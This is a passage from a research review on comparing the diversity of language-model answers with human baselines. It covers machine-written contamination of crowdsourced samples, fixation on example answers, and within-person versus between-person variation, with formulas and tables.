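Removing answers because they look alike would also delete human repetition and make the baseline look more varied than it is. Records of copying and pasting are a safer basis for removal because they don't depend on an answer's content.

### What happens to spread in a mixed sample

Suppose a share f of the answers in a human baseline come from machines. Two answers drawn at random are both human with probability (1 − f)², both from machines with probability f², and one of each with probability 2f(1 − f). The expected crowding of the whole set is therefore

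κ_mixed = (1 − f)²κ_human + 2f(1 − f)κ_cross + f²κ_machine

where κ_cross is the average similarity between a human answer and a machine answer. The same formula works for the coordination index.

Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Xu and Malkin's cosines give a crowding of 0.67 for human answers and 0.77 for machine answers. They don't report how similar human answers are to machine answers, so any value for that is an assumption. If machines write 30% of the answers (f = 0.3), the weights are 0.49 for human pairs, 0.42 for mixed pairs and 0.09 for machine pairs. The overall crowding therefore depends much more on the unknown similarity between human and machine answers than on how similar machine answers are to each other.

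| Assumed similarity between human and machine answers | Crowding of the mixed set | Change in variety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | +7% |
| 0.65 | 0.67 | about 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.69 | −6% |
| 0.72 | 0.70 | −8% |

Machine answers increase variety in the first row even though they resemble one another more than human answers do. They bring in content that people seldom mention, as the scientists did in the dinner question. Crowding stays the same when

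κ_cross = κ_human − f(κ_machine − κ_human) / [2(1 − f)]

which is about 0.65 in this example. If the similarity is higher than that, adding machine answers makes the sample look less varied.

The last row shows the worst case. In a large set, the average cosine between two answers equals the squared length of the set's average arrow. The average cosine between answers from two different sets equals the product of their average arrows' lengths and the cosine of the angle between those arrows, so it can't exceed the product of the lengths. Here that limit is √(0.347 × 0.535), or 0.43, which gives a crowding of 0.72. A 30% share of machine answers could therefore reduce the measured variety by at most about 8%. In that case, a model with a true human-relative diversity ratio of 0.67 would score 0.73.

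If 8% of answers are machine-written, the share Xu and Malkin found on Prolific, variety falls by at most about 2%. At 84%, the share on Mechanical Turk, it falls by at most about 24%. At that higher share, variety would fall even if the similarity between human and machine answers were only 0.60, because most pairs would be two machine answers.

These limits apply to short opinions about drones and would be higher for more repetitive machine text. If 30% of Azad and Baten's slogan writers had submitted slogans as alike as GPT-5.4's, human crowding could have risen from 0.60 to as much as 0.67, reducing the measured variety by almost a fifth. Participants would probably use several models and word their requests differently, which should make the effect smaller.

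Xu and Malkin could calculate the missing similarity from the answers they already have. Researchers with other samples can measure crowding with and without the answers they suspect a machine wrote, after matching the sample sizes. A small difference would suggest that the suspected answers have little effect on the baseline, though it couldn't rule out an effect from undetected machine answers.

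## How shown examples pull answers together or apart

Researchers often include a sample answer in the instructions to show what they want. People who see it tend to give answers that share its features, which psychologists call fixation. A sample that everyone sees could therefore make a group's answers more alike, but an unfamiliar one could also lead people to ideas they wouldn't have had alone.

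### Cups, creatures and toys

Jansson and Smith first demonstrated fixation in design work in 1991. They gave engineering students and professional designers practical problems, such as designing a spill-proof disposable cup or a measuring cup for blind people. Half of the participants also saw a picture of an example design (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006, *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*). On all four problems, those who saw the picture used its features more often than the others did.

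Designers who saw an example copied even unsuitable features, and features the researchers had explicitly told them not to use. They also tended to copy omissions. The example measuring cup had no overflow device, and designers who saw it often left one out too.

Shown examples don't always pull answers together. Purcell, Williams and Gero, in *Fixation Effects*, added a second picture and designers from other disciplines. They found clear fixation only when designers from the original discipline saw the original picture. A picture may influence designers mainly when it uses principles they know from their own field.

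Copying part of a cup can also be sensible, since the example already partly solves the problem. *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) therefore used tasks with no practical problem to solve. Students had 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could for an imaginary planet like Earth, and another 20 to invent toys. About half of them saw three examples for 90 seconds before each task. All three example creatures had four legs, antennae and a tail, and all three example toys involved a ball, electronics and a lot of physical activity.

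In the first experiment, with 94 students, those who had seen the examples gave 37% of their creatures a tail, compared with 15% for those who hadn't. They included a ball in 31% of their toys, compared with 11% for the others. The examples made little difference to the share of creatures with four legs or toys with electronics. Averaged over the three features, the examples raised the share from 11% to 24% for creatures and from 22% to 35% for toys. Students drew about three of each whether or not they had seen examples.

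In a second experiment, a 23-minute delay between the examples and the task did not significantly weaken the effect. The third experiment tested whether students copied because they thought they were supposed to. Smith and colleagues divided 80 students into four equal groups and showed three of the groups the example creatures. One of these three groups then read that such examples restrict creativity and that their own ideas should be as different from the examples as possible. Another read that the examples were among the best ideas so far and that similar ideas would be preferable.

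| Share of creatures with the feature | No examples | Examples only | Examples, told to differ | Examples, told to be similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antennae | 20% | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| Tail | 16% | 34% | 53% | 62% |
| Four legs | 13% | 20% | 22% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 16% | 25% | 33% | 44% |

Students told to be different copied at least as much as those who received no extra instruction. With 20 students in each group, the rises from 25% to 33% and from 16% to 25% could easily be chance. But students told to be different used the features significantly more often than students who saw no examples, so the instruction did not remove the examples' effect. Smith and colleagues conclude that the copying was unintentional.

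However, the instruction was vague. A student could draw a creature with wings and six eyes, consider it very different from the examples, and still give it a tail. Chrysikou and Weisberg later found that warning people about an example's flaws did not stop them from repeating them, but telling people to avoid the flaws helped. Even specific instructions can fail, as they did with Jansson and Smith's designers. Ward, Patterson and colleagues list several other experiments in which students copied examples they had recently seen despite instructions not to, including experiments in which they invented toys, carpets and extraterrestrial animals.

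All these figures measure how close designs are to the examples, not how much they differ from each other. In the first experiment, 15% of creatures drawn without examples had tails, compared with 37% of those drawn with examples. The chance that two students' creatures both had tails therefore rose from about 2% to 14%, but the chance that they matched on this feature, both with tails or both without, fell from about 75% to 53%. By that measure, copying would have made the group more alike only if more than 85% of the creatures had ended up with tails. Smith and colleagues did not compare whole designs between students, so their experiments establish fixation but don't show that students' designs became more alike.

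### Starting from what is already in mind

The usual explanation is that people begin with whatever is most active in memory and change it a little. Ward calls this structured imagination, because new ideas keep much of the structure of familiar categories. When Ward asked people to imagine animals on other planets, they tended to draw symmetrical creatures with limbs and sense organs, even when told to use their wildest imagination. People who said they had started from a particular Earth animal drew less innovative creatures than the rest.

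Less creative people may be more likely to start from a known animal, which could also explain that last finding. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random who saw examples. They propose that a researcher's example works like an animal that a person happens to remember, and that it may also block other ideas. They compare this blocking to a known memory effect, in which people who have learned a list of words recall fewer of the remaining words when given some of them as hints.

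Perttula and Liikkanen offer a different explanation. If the examples include ideas that people would probably have thought of anyway, people have fewer ideas left to add when the task begins. In an earlier experiment, half of the participants saw examples at the start and half saw them after twenty minutes. The first group covered fewer categories in total, as one would expect if the second group had already listed the common ideas before seeing the examples.

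If people copy the example, more of their answers will match, but if they treat it as already taken, the effect is the same as if everyone had rejected that answer. In the earlier hypothetical case, people can think of 43 uses for a brick, 30% of them think of a doorstop first, and the coordination index is 0.14. If the instructions mention a doorstop and nobody repeats it, the index falls to 0.11. Showing a common answer as an example could therefore make answers slightly more varied, as long as people avoid it and don't all move to a similar use, such as a paperweight.

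Keeping examples in view may help people avoid copying them. Perttula and Liikkanen cite work by Landau and others in which people copied less when they paid more attention to where their ideas came from, and they suggest that visible examples make this easier. Smith and colleagues took their examples away before the students began drawing, so an online participant who can still see the sample answer while typing may copy less than those students did.

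### When examples help

Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories, but their ideas were more novel. Copying was also associated with higher quality. The benefits were larger when the examples were few and uncommon. Sio and colleagues suggest that a single unusual example leads people to explore one remote area in depth instead of moving among more familiar ones.

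People also seem to copy common examples more. Perttula and Liikkanen report that in one of their experiments, people reproduced examples most when the ideas were statistically common. This fits Purcell and colleagues' finding that the example had to match the designer's field. But an example that seems unrelated to the problem can slow people down.

In *Toward Collaborative Ideation at Scale*, Siangliulue, Arnold and colleagues varied the examples they showed to participants from Mechanical Turk. People had four minutes to write birthday messages for Mary, a firefighter turning 50. Some saw no examples. Others saw three messages from earlier participants, drawn at random for each person from either a pool of 52 or the 11 most creative messages in that pool. The examples stayed on the screen.

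Among the 127 people who passed an attention check, those shown creative examples wrote the most creative messages on average, scoring 0.21 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.09 for people shown no examples and −0.08 for people shown ordinary ones. Only the difference between the creative-example and ordinary-example groups was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that creative examples are better than none.

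People also wrote more varied messages when their three examples differed more from one another. The reported statistics for this result seem to contain an error, since the p-value of 0.028 fits a t statistic but not the F statistic printed beside it. If the F statistic is right, the result isn't significant. The variety of messages did not differ significantly between people who saw the most varied sets of examples and people who saw none.

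The messages showed little sign of simple copying. They resembled the examples less when the examples were creative or varied than when they were ordinary or uniform. One person who saw a joke about how many firefighters it takes to put out fifty candles wrote a warning to get the fire department ready because the candles were about to be lit. Borrowing a theme and doing something new with it, as this person did, may explain how someone can be influenced by an example and still be original.

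The timing of examples may also matter. Siangliulue and colleagues suspect that examples help most when people have run out of their own ideas. The title of a related study states its main finding: *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*. Other researchers have found it better to show examples before people begin. The evidence in this field is generally hard to combine. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review that focuses on 25 experiments with a similar approach, counts 14 factors that researchers varied and reports that methods and results differ widely.

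### One example for everyone, or a different one for each person

Most of this research asks what an example does to one person's ideas. For between-person spread, it also matters whether everyone sees the same example. Suppose that a share f of people adopt the example they see, and the rest answer as they would have without it. The earlier formula for a sample that mixes human and machine answers then applies, with examples in place of machine answers:

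c_new = f²e + 2f(1 − f)x + (1 − f)²c

Here c is the coordination index without examples, e is the chance that two people's examples match, and x is the chance that an example matches an ordinary answer. The value of e is 1 when everyone sees the same example and 0 when each person sees a different one.

The value of f depends on the task. In Smith and colleagues' first experiment, the share of creatures with tails rose from 15% to 37%, as it would if participants copied the tail from the examples for about a quarter of the creatures. The table applies the formula to the 43 uses for a brick, assuming that either a quarter or half of the participants adopt their example.

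| What participants see | Index if a quarter adopt it | Index if half adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A doorstop, for everyone | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| One rare use, the same for everyone | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| An earlier person's first idea, drawn at random for each participant | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One of the forty rare uses, drawn at random for each participant | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Showing everyone "doorstop" as an example reduces variety the most, because people who adopt it match one another and also match everyone who would have said "doorstop" anyway. Showing a single rare use reduces variety much less. If only 10% of people adopt the rare use, variety rises slightly, with an index of 0.13, because some people give up a common answer for a rare one.

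Showing people random ideas from earlier participants does not change the index, however many people copy them, because someone who copies a randomly chosen person is as likely to say "doorstop" as someone who answers alone. Showing people different examples is sure to increase spread if the examples match both one another and ordinary answers less often than ordinary answers match each other. If each person sees a random rare use, the index falls even though many participants are fixated, and it would reach 0.025 if everyone copied. Within-person spread could fall at the same time, because each person's own list might still contain little except variations on one use.

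Sio and colleagues found that showing people one uncommon example makes each person's ideas more novel. But if a researcher shows everyone the same uncommon example, the answers may become more alike even as judges rate each one as more novel.

Siangliulue and colleagues drew examples separately for each participant, but they measured variety only within each participant's own set of messages. They could use the same data to measure variety across participants, by taking one message from each person and comparing the spread among those who saw ordinary examples with the spread among those who saw none. The calculation predicts little difference.

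Experiments with language models offer a rough parallel. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked models for new products that college students could buy for less than $50. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave significantly more varied ideas when the researchers gave different sessions different personas or design constraints, such as a nursing student who works night shifts or a rule that the product must fold flat into an envelope. Adding random Shakespeare sonnets helped much less, so the added text apparently needs to be relevant to the task. In a particularly successful method, the researchers gave the model a different student's idea each time and asked for another solution to the same problem. This resembles giving each participant a different example, though the model was told to depart from the student's solution.

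### Ideas from a language model

A language model may give much the same idea to many people who consult it separately. Several experiments have found that consulting a model improves individual answers but makes the group's answers more alike.

The results for individual quality are mostly positive. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which judges rated stories written with AI assistance as more creative. Lee and Chung found the same for people who used ChatGPT to think of gifts, toys and new uses for household items, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). But *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports a visual design study by Wadinambiarachchi and others in which people given the image generator Midjourney produced less original designs than those who used Google Image Search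 or had no help. The Midjourney users often imitated parts of the generated images.

AI assistance reduced collective variety in all three experiments. The AI-assisted stories resembled one another more than the unassisted ones, and the designs made with Midjourney varied less than the others. A reanalysis of Lee and Chung's data found less variety in every set of ideas produced with ChatGPT. In the most extreme case, only 6% of the toy ideas overlapped with no other idea in the set, compared with 100% of the ideas from people without AI. Differences in sample size or sorting rules are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

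As with machine-written answers in a human sample, the effect depends on how many people adopt the model's ideas. Suppose two of the model's ideas for using a brick match 40% of the time, and one of them matches an ordinary person's first idea 5% of the time. If a quarter of people adopt the model's ideas, the index falls from 0.14 to 0.12, which means the group's answers become slightly more varied. If 80% adopt them, the index rises to 0.28. The convergence in these experiments therefore suggests that people relied heavily on the AI's ideas, or that those ideas were already close to what many people would have said.

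These experiments don't all isolate the effect of seeing an example. Someone with access to ChatGPT can submit its text with few changes, which is closer to handing over the task than to being inspired by an example. The Midjourney experiment is a clearer case of fixation, because people worked the generated elements into their own designs.

### Sample answers in instructions and prompts

The sample answer in a crowdsourcing task is usually the same for every participant, and researchers tend to choose a clear, typical one. Examples should reduce spread the most under these conditions, which could greatly affect a comparison with a language model. If the model's answers have an index of 0.40, its human-relative diversity ratio is 0.70 against people who saw no example. If all the participants saw "doorstop" and a quarter of them adopted it, the ratio would be 0.81. If half adopted it, the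 ratio would be 1.06, and the model would appear more varied than people.

Examples may not improve answers. In a crowdsourcing experiment described by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023), people who looked at example photographs came up with fewer and lower-quality final ideas than people who saw none.

Researchers who need to explain the format could use an example from another task, for instance by showing a use for a shoe before asking about a brick. That should prevent people from copying the answer itself, though they might still copy its length, tone or general approach. Researchers could also show each participant a different example, but the examples need to be varied, and the instructions should say whether people may reuse them. Researchers who want to know how people answer without help should leave examples out.

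Terwiesch and colleagues tested sample answers in a model's prompt by giving GPT-4 the request that students had received in a 2021 course, either alone or with six ideas that had scored well in earlier years. They compared 100 ideas from each version with 200 from the students, and asked college-age Americans to rate how novel the products seemed and how likely they would be to buy them.

| Source of ideas | Average cosine similarity | Rated novelty | Rated likelihood of purchase |
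|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.221 | 40.6% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.414 | 36.7% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4, six examples | 0.428 | 36.1% | 49.3% |

The examples made GPT-4's ideas slightly more alike. The difference of 0.014 was only just significant (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.027) and much smaller than the gap between GPT-4 and the students. The model's human-relative diversity ratio fell from 0.75 to 0.73. People were somewhat more willing to buy the products, and the ideas were slightly less novel, but neither change was significant. GPT-4 may have had less variety to lose because its answers were already so similar without examples.

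The students did not see the six ideas, so the experiment cannot show whether examples affect people and models differently. A direct test would give people and a model the same request, with and without the same examples, and compare how much answers vary from person to person with how much they vary across separate model conversations. A third condition, in which each person and each conversation gets a different example, would show whether varied examples increase variety as much for people as they do for models.

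## Many answers from one person against one answer from many people

A researcher who asks one language model for a slogan in fifty separate conversations can compare the results with one slogan from each of fifty people, or with fifty slogans from one person. One person's slogans will usually be less varied, because they all reflect the same tastes, memories and habits. The model's slogans could therefore seem repetitive compared with those from fifty people but varied compared with those from one person.

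### How the two kinds of spread combine

Many human baselines fall between these extremes, because several people each give several answers. Suppose n people give r answers each. For any one answer, r − 1 of the others come from the same person and (n − 1)r come from other people. If w is the average similarity of two answers from the same person, and b is the average similarity of two answers from different people, then the average similarity of all pairs is

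s = [(r − 1)w + (n − 1)r b] / (nr − 1)

The table applies this to fifty answers, with hypothetical similarities of w = 0.70 and b = 0.45. The last column gives the human-relative diversity ratio of a model whose answers have an average similarity of 0.60.

| Source of the fifty human answers | Average similarity | Model's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty people, one answer each | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Ten people, five answers each | 0.47 | 0.76 |
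| One person, fifty answers | 0.70 | 1.33 |

The set from ten people is almost as varied as the set from fifty, because only 4 in every 49 pairs of answers come from the same person. Even if each person's answers were much more alike, with w at 0.90, the average would rise only to 0.49. Among the slogans from Azad and Baten's 95 participants, only about 1% of pairs come from the same person. A pooled figure therefore mostly measures how much answers vary between people, and is almost unaffected by how much each person's own answers vary.

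Asking each person once also can't show whether answers vary between people or within each person. Suppose half of one group always associates "obligation" with gray and the other half always associates it with blue. In a second group, everyone is equally likely to say either color each time they are asked. In both groups, two people picked at random would agree half the time. But if asked twice, people in the first group would always repeat their answer, while people in the second would repeat it only half the time.

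Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, use data that can separate differences between people from variation in one person's answers. Participants chose which of 88 colors they most associated with a word such as "chalk", and later chose again for the same word. Murthy and colleagues call a population heterogeneous if its members have meaningfully different associations, and none of the ten models they tested was as heterogeneous as people on this task.

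### How far people repeat themselves

In 1984 Bellezza asked people to name members of common categories, then asked them again a week later. Overlap was measured by the common-element correlation, the number of items two lists share divided by the square root of the product of their lengths. For lists of equal length, this is the proportion of items they share. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) gives the average as 0.69 for two lists from the same person and 0.44 for lists from different people. If every list had ten birds, a person's two lists would share about seven, and lists from two different people would share four or five.

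People repeat themselves less when they define categories than when they name category members. Hampton and Passanisi, in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, report that when Bellezza asked people to define categories on two occasions, overlap was 0.48 for the same person and 0.22 for different people. A person's two definitions thus overlapped more than twice as much as two people's did, though both figures are lower than for category members. Slogans and stories leave people even more freedom than definitions, so overlap might be lower still, but two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

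Barsalou studied ratings instead of lists. People rated how typical items were of a category, then rated them again after a delay of between an hour and a month. For all delays except the shortest, a person's two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.80 on average. Ratings from two different people correlated at 0.30 to 0.60 on average, depending on the group.

Scott argues that free recall varies more than ratings because it depends on a person's mood and on what they have recently seen or thought about. This matters for the debate Scott was addressing, about whether people's concepts are stable. It is less important for a human baseline, since a person who names a robin still adds it to the set of answers, even if they only thought of it because they had just seen one.

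But some differences between people last. Hampton and Passanisi had students in Sicily rate the typicality of items and the importance of features twice, a week apart. Pairs of students who gave similar ratings the first time also tended to do so the second time. Hampton and Passanisi also describe a study by Verheyen and Storms in which people seemed to have two ideas of what a sport is. One group counted darts, chess and billiards as sports about 80% of the time but hiking only 40%, while the other group did the reverse. Asking one person from either group many times would not reveal the other group's view.

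### One sitting or several

Bellezza's participants answered on two separate days. Most studies of idea generation instead collect all of a person's answers in one sitting, when the person remembers earlier answers and tries not to repeat them.

People almost never repeat an item within a list, so a measure that counts exact matches can make one person look more varied than a crowd. Suppose everyone lists ten members of a category, with the overlaps that Bellezza found. If a researcher draws one item at random from each of two lists, the chance of a match is the overlap divided by ten, which is 0.044 for lists from two people and 0.069 for one person's lists from different weeks. If the researcher instead draws two items from a single list, the chance is about zero.

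If each of a person's answers were independent of the others, people would on average match themselves at least as often as they match each other. Suppose one person gives a certain answer with probability x and another gives it with probability y. The chance that both give it is xy, which is never more than (x² + y²)/2, the average of their chances of giving it twice. The same holds when these chances are added up over all possible answers. If people match themselves less often than they match each other, they are probably avoiding their earlier answers.

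Azad and Baten's data on alternative uses fit this pattern. For each of five objects, 109 people listed up to six uses. Of the 604 uses for a shoe, 72 repeated an earlier answer. For a button, only 20 of 603 did. People had little reason to write the same use twice, so nearly all of these repeats probably repeated someone else's answer.

People who avoid repeating an answer may still give similar ones, such as "doorstop" and then "paperweight". One person's answers could therefore be more alike than a crowd's on a measure based on embeddings, even if they contain fewer exact repeats.

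Lu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much each person's answers varied. They showed 176 people from Prolific a list of objects in a living room and asked each to invent at least three activities to pass the time. The diversity score was the average cosine distance between a person's activities. People who preferred to think systematically scored relatively higher in a room with fewer entertaining objects, and people who relied on intuition scored relatively higher in a room with more of them. The same list of objects may therefore widen one person's answers and narrow another's, and a group average could hide both effects.

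### What a second guess adds

Psychologists have compared one person's repeated answers with other people's answers most thoroughly for numerical guesses. The average of many people's guesses is often close to the truth because their errors partly cancel out. Vul and Pashler (2008) tested whether averaging one person's guesses also reduces error. They asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess. Some people gave it immediately and others three weeks later.

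Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, give the average squared errors from that experiment.

| Second guess | First guess alone | Second guess alone | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Three weeks later | 542 | 610 | 447 |

Averaging reduced the error of the first guess by 8% when people guessed again immediately and by 18% when they waited. These errors also show how far apart the guesses were, because

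error of the average = (error 1 + error 2)/4 × 2 − D/4

where D is the average squared difference between a person's two guesses. D works out at 354 for immediate guesses and 516 for delayed ones, so a typical gap between the two guesses was about 19 percentage points with no delay and 23 after three weeks. The delay seems to have increased within-person spread, though only modestly.

Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plan they had registered in advance, and again found that averaging helped both immediately and after three weeks. However, according to *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018), their replication did not confirm that averaging helped more after the delay. Participants in the immediate condition answered in supervised groups, while those in the delayed condition answered online, so the delay was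 not the only difference between the conditions.

van Dolder and van den Assem had far more data. For seven weeks in each of three years, visitors to a chain of Dutch casinos could guess how many objects were in a large transparent container, with a prize of €100,000 for the closest guess. The visitors made about 1.2 million guesses, and about 60,000 people a year guessed more than once.

The analysis divides a guess's error, on a logarithmic scale, into three parts:

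error = μ + u + v

Here μ is the error that everyone shares, u is a lasting error particular to the person, and v is a fluctuation that changes with every guess. If u has variance τ² and v has variance σ², the expected squared error is

t guesses from one person: μ² + τ² + σ²/t

one guess from each of T people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

Averaging more guesses from one person reduces only the fluctuation, while averaging guesses from different people also reduces the lasting personal errors. Setting the two expressions equal and letting t grow without limit gives T = 1 + σ²/τ², the number of people whose combined guesses are as good as an unlimited number of guesses from one person.

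After removing the effect of learning, van Dolder and van den Assem found that this number was only about 1.5, because the variance between people was about twice the variance within them. With τ² = 2, σ² = 1 and no shared error, a single guess has an expected squared error of 3. Averaging it with the same person's second guess reduces the error to 2.5, while averaging it with another person's guess reduces it to 1.5, a reduction three times as large.

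A person's first two guesses were less alike when more time passed between them. Their correlation was over 0.8 when the person submitted both at once and about 0.5 when several weeks separated them. Averaging reduced error by 16–18% without the delay and by about 30% with it. The delay may not explain all of this difference, because players chose when to guess again and could talk to other people in the meantime. Even for players who typically waited more than six days between guesses, averaging endless guesses from one player would be only as accurate as averaging single guesses from about 1.7 people, once the effect of learning was removed.

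Asking people to think differently before they answer again can also make the average of their two answers more accurate. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) calls this dialectical bootstrapping. People consider why their first estimate might be wrong, then make a second one from different assumptions. In the test, 101 students in Basel dated 40 historical events (Bownds, 2009, *How to enhance the wisdom of one*). The British Psychological Society reports that averaging improved accuracy by 4.1% for people who used the method, compared with 0.3% for people who simply made two best estimates. People who are simply asked again may repeat the same date, which leaves the average unchanged, so the benefit may come from giving a different second answer rather than from any particular way of thinking.

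### From numbers to words

Nobody can average a doorstop and a weapon, and a slogan has no true value to approach. The gains in accuracy therefore don't carry over to open-ended prompts, but the division into lasting and momentary differences does. Azad and Baten's measure of variety, 1 minus crowding, is exactly a quarter of the squared distance between the tips of two arrows of length 1. If a person's answers are independent of one another, then

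(1 − w) / (1 − b) = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

The left side is one person's variety as a share of the population's. This share would be a third if answers varied the way the casino guesses did. It is 55% in the earlier example, where the similarities were 0.70 and 0.45.

This share determines how a published score would change if a researcher compared the model with one person instead of a population. Claude Sonnet 4.5's slogans have about two thirds of a population's variety, so they would be as varied as one person's if the share were also two thirds. If the share were one third, Claude's slogans would be about twice as varied as one person's, but GPT-5.4's, with 0.18 of the population's variety, would still be about half as varied. The true share for slogans could be quite different. To estimate it, researchers would need people to write slogans for the same phone on several occasions, far enough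 apart for them to forget what they wrote.

Remembering an earlier answer affects numerical guesses and lists of ideas differently. The casino players' guesses were closest to each other when they made them in one sitting, perhaps because they started from the number they remembered. People listing ideas try not to repeat the ones they remember. Waiting several weeks between answers therefore tends to make a person's numerical guesses differ more, but makes the person more likely to repeat an idea.

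### Asking a model for a list or asking it afresh

A model that receives the same prompt in a new conversation has no record of its earlier answers, so it can't deliberately avoid them as it can when writing a list. This is similar to the difference between a person who answers on separate occasions and one who answers in a single sitting.

| Human procedure | Closest procedure for a model |
|---|---|
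| Many people give one answer each | Separate conversations, each with a different persona |
| One person lists many answers in one sitting | One conversation that asks for a list |
| One person answers again weeks later | Separate conversations with the same prompt |

The match is only approximate, because a persona changes the prompt but not the model, and a person can remember an answer for weeks.

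Suppose a model can give only five uses for a brick. When the model is asked for one use, its answer is a doorstop 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, so two separate conversations match 40% of the time. If a researcher asks for five different uses, every list contains all five. No use repeats within a list, so a single list shows no sign of a problem, but fifty lists would still contain only five different uses. If the researcher draws one use at random from each list, two draws match 20% of the time. Asking for a list therefore halves the coordination index without adding any new uses.

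In Azad and Baten's comparison, many human slogans came later in a person's list, so they were probably less common, while every model slogan was the first in its conversation. Researchers could correct this by using only each person's first slogan, which would probably make the human set less varied, or by asking the model for about seven slogans and drawing one from each conversation, which would probably make the model's set more varied. Either change would raise the model's score, but nobody can tell from the existing data by how much.

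### Choosing a person first

When people may give as many answers as they like, a pooled set gives the most weight to whoever writes the most. Suppose that nine people give three answers each and a tenth gives 23. The tenth person supplies 46% of the answers, and in 23% of all pairs, both answers come from the same person. If similarity averages 0.70 between answers from the same person and 0.45 between answers from different people, the average across all pairs is 0.51. It would be 0.47 if everyone gave five answers, so the set looks less varied only because one person gave so many of the answers.

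Azad and Baten avoid this problem by drawing people first and then one answer from each, so someone who wrote thirty slogans counts no more than someone who wrote three. Repeating the draw many times and averaging the results uses all the answers while keeping people equally weighted. The same person can come up twice in a draw, but with 95 people this affects only about 1% of pairs.

The method matters more for some tasks than others. On the alternative uses task, the limit of six uses per object stopped any one person from dominating, but the slogan task had no limit. Prolific people may also have different ideas from everyone else. In one of the studies of serial order, they tended to be less original, so pooling all the ideas would have given too much weight to conventional ones.

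Sampling people first also gives a more honest picture of the amount of evidence. Five answers from each of ten people are less informative about a population than one answer from each of fifty. For estimating an average, the usual formula for the equivalent number of independent answers is

nr / [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

where ρ here is the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between people. If that share is two thirds, as in the casino guesses, the fifty answers are worth about 14 independent ones. A margin of error that treats them as fifty would be too narrow.

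This method estimates how much answers vary between people and, by design, leaves out how much each person's own answers vary. To measure that, researchers should calculate the average similarity between the ideas in each person's list, then average those figures across people.

### One person or a population

The case for comparing a model with a population is that many people use the same model. If a hundred companies ask it for slogans, the alternative is slogans from a hundred different marketing teams, not a hundred slogans from one person. Azad and Baten build this into a simple model of the cost of sharing a source of ideas. If X other people use the same source, and its answers have an excess crowding of Δ compared with people's, the share of an idea's distinctiveness value that a user loses is

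1 − e^(−XΔ)

For GPT-5.4's slogans, this is 28% with one other user and 96% with ten, compared with 12% and 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If a researcher instead measured Δ against one person's repeated answers, Δ might be zero, and the formula would imply that sharing the model has no downside however many companies use it. That would be wrong, because those companies would otherwise have had different people writing their slogans.

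The percentages are less reliable. The formula uses an average difference in similarity as the chance that two slogans are too alike, but an excess crowding of 0.13 on an embedding measure doesn't mean that 13% of pairs are. It also assumes that the slogans users publish are as similar as the ones the model writes, although users may choose among them or edit them. The argument for using a population as the baseline doesn't depend on these assumptions.

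One argument for comparing a model with one person is that people often use it in place of one. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten slogans might otherwise have asked one copywriter, and wants to know whether the ten will differ from each other. The fair comparison is then with ten slogans that one copywriter writes in a sitting. For some prompts, such as a request for the best car to buy, repetition may even be desirable, because a good adviser would also give consistent answers.

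Researchers who use models to simulate human participants need to match both the variety within each person's answers and the variety between people. A simulated population could have realistic variety overall even if every simulated person answered at random, with no lasting differences between them. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the values and thinking style of each of their 176 participants, so that each profile stood for one person. They asked people to rate all 575 activities from the human participants but only the first activity from each profile. This counts every simulated person equally but gives more weight to human participants who wrote more, and it compares the model's first ideas with people's first and later ones.

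A population is therefore the right baseline for claims that a shared model makes a culture more uniform, and one person is the right baseline for claims about how useful the model's list is to a single user. Researchers who have collected several answers from each person can report w and b separately to support either comparison. To do the same for a model, they can ask it for a list of the same length in each of many conversations and compare the answers within and between conversations.

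## How human baselines for language models have been collected

Researchers comparing language models with people have taken their human answers from paid online participants, students, hobby writers and themselves. They have usually tested the models under several conditions but the people under only one. Azad and Baten's May 2026 comparison is a clear example because it uses three human baselines and gives most of the instructions in full.

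### Three baselines and nine scores

The 95 slogan writers worked for three minutes at the local minimum wage. Almost two thirds of them had at least a bachelor's degree. The instructions asked for "as many creative marketing slogans as you can" and included no sample slogan.

For the alternative uses task, Azad and Baten used an earlier dataset in which 109 people gave 3,047 uses for a shoe, a button, a key, a wooden pencil and a car tire. They don't report how long these people had, what they earned or exactly what instructions they received.

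The 87 stories, each by a different author, came from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others reply with stories. Azad and Baten chose three prompts that called for very short pieces, including one about a parachute that won't open.

GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave 50 answers to every request at a temperature of 1.0. The slogan request was nearly the same as the one people read, but it asked for exactly one slogan and included a note calling it a creativity test. For stories, Azad and Baten told the models to respond as a human participant would.

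The table gives the human-relative diversity ratio with these plain instructions, and then the ratio when the models also received one of 32 personality profiles.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans | 0.18 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.96 | 0.66 → 0.93 |
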